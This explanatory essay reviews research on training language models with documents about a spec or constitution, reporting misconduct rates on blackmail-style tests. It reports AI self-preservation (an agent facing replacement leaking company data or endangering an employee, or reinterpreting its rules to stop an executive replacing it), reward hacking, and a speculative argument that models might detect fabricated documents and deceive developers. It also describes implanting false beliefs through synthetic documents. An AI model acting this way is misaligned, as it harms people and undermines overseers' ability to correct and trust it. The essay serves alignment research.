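In the clearest example, Li and colleagues used a set of chats in which an assistant states cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. They wrote two specs that explain these preferences differently, one by a general liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for things associated with America. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

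The two models then differed on subjects that the chats never mentioned. The first preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents and then on general instructions, without the cheese chats, showed the intended values less strongly. The chats apparently made the models more likely to act on the value that the documents had connected with their cheese preferences.

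The cheese chats were an easy case because nothing in them contradicted either spec. In the shipping experiments in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, by contrast, a few profit-favouring examples overrode the charter. These examples contained only 45,000 or 80,000 tokens (the paper gives both figures), while the documents about the charter contained 190 million. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

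### Agents facing replacement

Li and colleagues also tested the method on scenarios like Anthropic's blackmail simulation, in which an email agent facing replacement could protect itself by leaking company data or endangering an employee. The spec for this experiment explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about being replaced.

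The fine-tuning chats were much simpler than the test, in which the agent has to use tools and read a long series of emails. Each chat was a single exchange with a user. In one version, the assistant also wrote out its reasoning, and fine-tuning on this version alone was the main baseline.

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
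| Documents, then chats | 5% | 7% |

Li and colleagues report that neither the documents nor the chats alone came close to matching the combination, but they give the remaining figures only in a chart. Their claim fits Qwen2.5 better than Qwen3. On Qwen2.5, the chats with reasoning lowered misconduct by 20 points and the combination lowered it by 63. On Qwen3, those chats lowered it by 40 points, and the combination lowered it by only 7 more.

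Training on documents and then on chats without reasoning also did better than training on chats with reasoning, for both models. This could help developers who read a model's written reasoning to catch misconduct, since training directly on that reasoning may make it less revealing.

Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. Training on the documents first greatly reduced the number of examples needed to reach a similar result.

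| Model and chats | Reduction in fine-tuning data |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | About 40 times |
| Qwen3-32B, without written reasoning | About 60 times |
| Qwen3-32B, with written reasoning | About 10 times |

With a 60-fold reduction, 1,250 examples would be as effective as 75,000, but this comparison leaves out the resources needed to generate the documents and train on them. On Qwen3, fine-tuning alone caught up when there were enough examples with written reasoning, and misconduct came close to zero with or without the documents. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that the benefit may not persist when a developer does a lot of reasoning training. But the test had become too easy to reveal any remaining difference, and they ran each of these experiments only once.

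In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explains that the agent tests used models that had already been through chat training. The team wanted to know whether the documents could reduce misconduct in finished models. The results are therefore more relevant to someone starting from a released chat model, but they are weaker evidence for the usual order, in which training on the documents comes before chat training.

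The training also made the released Qwen3 models worse than the original on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Li and colleagues did not measure this loss. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) report it in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* and attribute it to the fine-tuning chats, which Claude wrote in a style unlike Qwen's own. When they repeated the fine-tuning with some of Qwen's own answers to ordinary requests mixed in, the model kept most of its GPQA score and misconduct stayed low. Mixing in Claude's answers to the same requests instead didn't help. They leave open whether documents written by another model cause similar damage.

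### Rules alone and rules with reasons

To compare specs that only list rules with specs that also explain the values behind them, Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five core rules. The first had only the rules, the second added the reasons for each, and the third divided each rule into many detailed subrules. The second and third were equal in length, and the researchers generated the same amount of training data from all three.

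Both additions reduced misconduct compared with the rules alone. They differed most clearly in what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. For instance, an agent might argue that its duty to protect the company requires it to stop an executive from replacing it.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
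|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

These results support giving reasons, but they don't show that judgement is generally better than rules. Detailed subrules also improved behaviour, and the large difference between the two longer specs appears in only one kind of bad reasoning, mostly in one model.

Some of the benefit of adding an explanation to training data may have nothing to do with its content. De la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned a small model on mathematics answers with the final result in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of those answers. When each training response began with a sentence stating that the assistant always boxes its answers, the rate rose to 94.5%. But an irrelevant sentence about the question being one of a larger set also raised the rate, to 62.5%, which the researchers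 can't explain. The experiment used chats, and its explanation only stated the rule, so a similar control with documents would be valuable.

Explanations also seem to work less well when the documents contain no examples. The charter documents in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* included many examples of AI dispatchers applying the rules. For the two rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated, the researchers replaced those examples with an equal amount of general description. The benefit of midtraining for those rules was then "reduced by a factor of 0.73" in GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 in a Gemma model. It isn't clear whether these numbers are the share lost, which would cut GLM's original 34-point gain to about 9 points, or the share that remained, which would cut it to about 25.

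The same study also used an invented programming language called Python 4, with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. Models trained first on documents about the language and then on worked solutions that used only half of its rules. As fine-tuning continued, they got better at the demonstrated rules but followed the others less often. Syntax is very different from ethics, but the result is a reason not to assume that a few demonstrations will get a model to follow everything a document describes.

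### Anthropic's constitution documents and stories

Anthropic has tried a similar approach on a larger scale with its own models. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI characters who live up to it. They then fine-tuned the models on a small, general set of chats. When the corpus was large and emphasised the stories, the blackmail rate in testing fell from 65% to 19%, even though the constitution doesn't directly mention the test situation.

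Models learned the constitution better from documents than from chats with the same content, and better from larger corpora than from smaller ones. Models that recalled more facts about the constitution also tended to give better answers to open questions about values and to blackmail less often. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had absorbed the constitution to some extent rather than just memorising it. The smaller corpora were not random samples of the larger ones, so differences in content may explain some of the trend, though the researchers expect this effect to be small.

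The models also did not fully identify with the character in the documents. They answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This difference remained after fine-tuning on good answers about values and was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.

The stories narrate the character's thoughts to show the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself. In an early experiment, training on 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that follows the constitution, without any other documents, significantly reduced misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues later added about 12,000 stories about an AI with good "mental health", such as one that sets boundaries or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Many of these stories were about ordinary conversations with users. Blackmail and other misconduct fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't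 know whether the psychological theme matters or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

The 19% blackmail rate is still high. Training on the advice chats led to a much lower rate of misconduct, but it was done on a finished model that misbehaved less to begin with, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Kutasov and colleagues recommend using documents, good chats and reinforcement learning together.

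### Persistence through reinforcement learning

To test whether the benefit lasts through the final stage of training, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a model in the class of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest line, and trained each further with reinforcement learning.

| Version | Documents | Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | General chats and agent tasks, mostly harmless uses such as mathematics and coding |
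| 2 | Constitution | The same as version 1 |
| 3 | Constitution | High-quality chats about avoiding harm |
| 4 | Constitution | High-quality answers about the model's values and beliefs |

The advantage from the documents and the high-quality chats lasted throughout reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues go further and conclude that the earlier training "interacts positively" with reinforcement learning and produces a better final model. Only the comparison between versions 1 and 2 isolates the effect of the documents, because the other two versions also had better chats. Reinforcement learning improved the models' factual recall of the constitution but not their scores on open questions about values, and this difference remains unexplained.

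The reinforcement learning in this experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, and the researchers chose tasks that seemed most likely to reduce misconduct. This made it a good test of whether ordinary safety training makes the documents unnecessary, and apparently such training does not. But the documents and the rewards encouraged similar behaviour. Training aimed only at capabilities would reward correct code or a completed task, perhaps regardless of how the model achieved it, and some tasks might even reward cheating.

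The evidence on that kind of training is less encouraging. OpenAI found little lasting benefit from its AI scenarios after reasoning training. That result may not apply to Anthropic's documents, because the scenarios showed good behaviour rather than explaining a spec. Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect of the shipping charter.

The evidence is more mixed for supervised fine-tuning on unrelated material. De la Fuente and Conmy took the two Qwen3 models released by Li and colleagues and trained them further on Qwen's own answers to ordinary requests. At its worst point, the model that had learned only from chats lost 88% of its improvement on the agent tests, while the model that had trained on the documents first lost 39%. The difference is large, but it comes from one run of each. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents about animal compassion lost their advantage after unrelated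 fine-tuning. De la Fuente and Conmy name reinforcement learning for capabilities as an important next test.

Anthropic's released models offer some indirect evidence. Every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 has been trained with these techniques, and presumably all of them also had a lot of capability training. They do much better than Claude 4 on the blackmail tests. But Anthropic also changed its training chats, reinforcement learning tasks and rewards over the same period, so the improvement can't be credited to the documents alone.

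Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating. They acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations, that most experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and that other developers may get different results. At least one other developer has tried this approach. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its intended traits and then on chats that demonstrate them. The team credits the chats with making the traits robust in unfamiliar situations.

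### How deeply models believe the documents

A model could repeat what its training documents say without relying on it anywhere else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested for this by teaching models false claims. They counted a belief as deep if the model used it in related tasks, kept it when challenged, and represented it internally much as it represents true statements.

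Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, trained on 40,000 synthetic documents about one false claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One such claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. When asked to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly the ovens wear out, the model usually used the false temperature without a reminder. It could apply what it had learned to a different kind of task, which matters for values too.

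The beliefs also mostly survived pressure. They weakened only slightly when a prompt told the model it had just been "finetuned on something false" and should answer from first principles. When another model pointed out contradictions in four-turn debates, the trained model often argued back. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, had no consistent effect. False claims were much easier to correct when they came from the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents to treat claims in its prompt as true. This made the claims more convincing, but the model still gave them up more easily than claims it had learned from documents in the ordinary way.

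A claim's plausibility made a large difference. Slocum and colleagues looked for signs of disbelief with a probe, a simple classifier for telling true statements from false ones based on the model's internal state. They used a smaller Llama model for the strictest version of this test.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Result of the strictest probe test |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Indistinguishable from true statements |
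| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Indistinguishable in three of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly detectable as false |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Mostly detectable as false |

The obvious errors were also the easiest to undo. The model trained on the false law of gravity applied it to physics problems but identified it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Testing a model with a single question can therefore give a misleading impression of what it believes.

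These results are fairly encouraging for documents about a constitution. The claim that Anthropic wants Claude to be honest is plausible and contradicts little that a base model has learned, so it probably resembles the claims in the first row. But Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts, and they warn that large connected sets of beliefs, or beliefs about what is right, may behave differently. A model could also firmly believe that its developer wants honesty and still deceive someone when a task rewards deception.

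### The fabrication objection

The LessWrong post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that this kind of training could make a capable model distrust its developer. The model might recognise the invented articles and stories as fabricated, because language models are good at inferring a text's source and nothing else in the training data refers to these documents. The post cites Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who found that models can learn which documents are reliable and give the others less weight.

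The next step in the argument is more speculative. The personality that post-training gives the model has to fit what the model has learned about its own training. Fiction offers a ready-made role in the child who discovers that its parents have lied about the world and rebels against them. A model that adopted this role might deceive its developers, who might find that hard to notice. The author calls the post speculative and later agrees that the evidence is weak, but thinks the possible harm justifies more research.

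One commenter, apparently a researcher on *Alignment Pretraining*, objects that nobody has observed such resentment, and that a model trained on good examples has no more reason to resent its developers than one whose behaviour they changed later by ordinary post-training. The commenter adds that in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the apparent reliability of a document's source made little or no difference to what models learned. The post's author answers that those experiments used about 20 million tokens per claim, whereas *Alignment Pretraining* used 11 billion. Larger models with a more accurate picture of the world might also come to treat alignment documents the way current models treat a false law of gravity.

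Another commenter doubts that a model would be aware of its situation early enough. It would have to understand during pretraining what the documents were for, or remember them in detail much later. By then it would probably have trained on many other kinds of synthetic text and would have no obvious reason to single these out. The author replies that a model may care that invented news reports make claims about the world, while synthetic mathematics exercises do not. On the LessWrong page for *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers accepts that a capable model might later identify such documents and suggests making them more realistic and varied. That might delay recognition, but it would also make the deception worse if the model found out.

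Experiments by Slocum and colleagues support part of the objection. Their strictest probes could usually distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements, and the synthetic documents used more words that express surprise than ordinary web text does. The documents can therefore leave a recognisable trace, but the researchers point out that this isn't the same as disbelief, and their models mostly kept the false beliefs even after a warning in the prompt. This is good evidence against an immediate problem in models of that size, but it doesn't show how a much more capable model would react.

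The objection applies more to some documents than to others. An invented news report about an AI that accepted its own shutdown makes a false claim about the world, but an essay on why Anthropic values honesty need not. The post itself praises Claude's constitution for setting out ethical principles without trying to change the model's picture of the world. Both the post's author and the critics support telling models what the documents are for. Anthropic's stories reduced misconduct even though they were clearly fictional, so telling models this may not reduce the benefit much.
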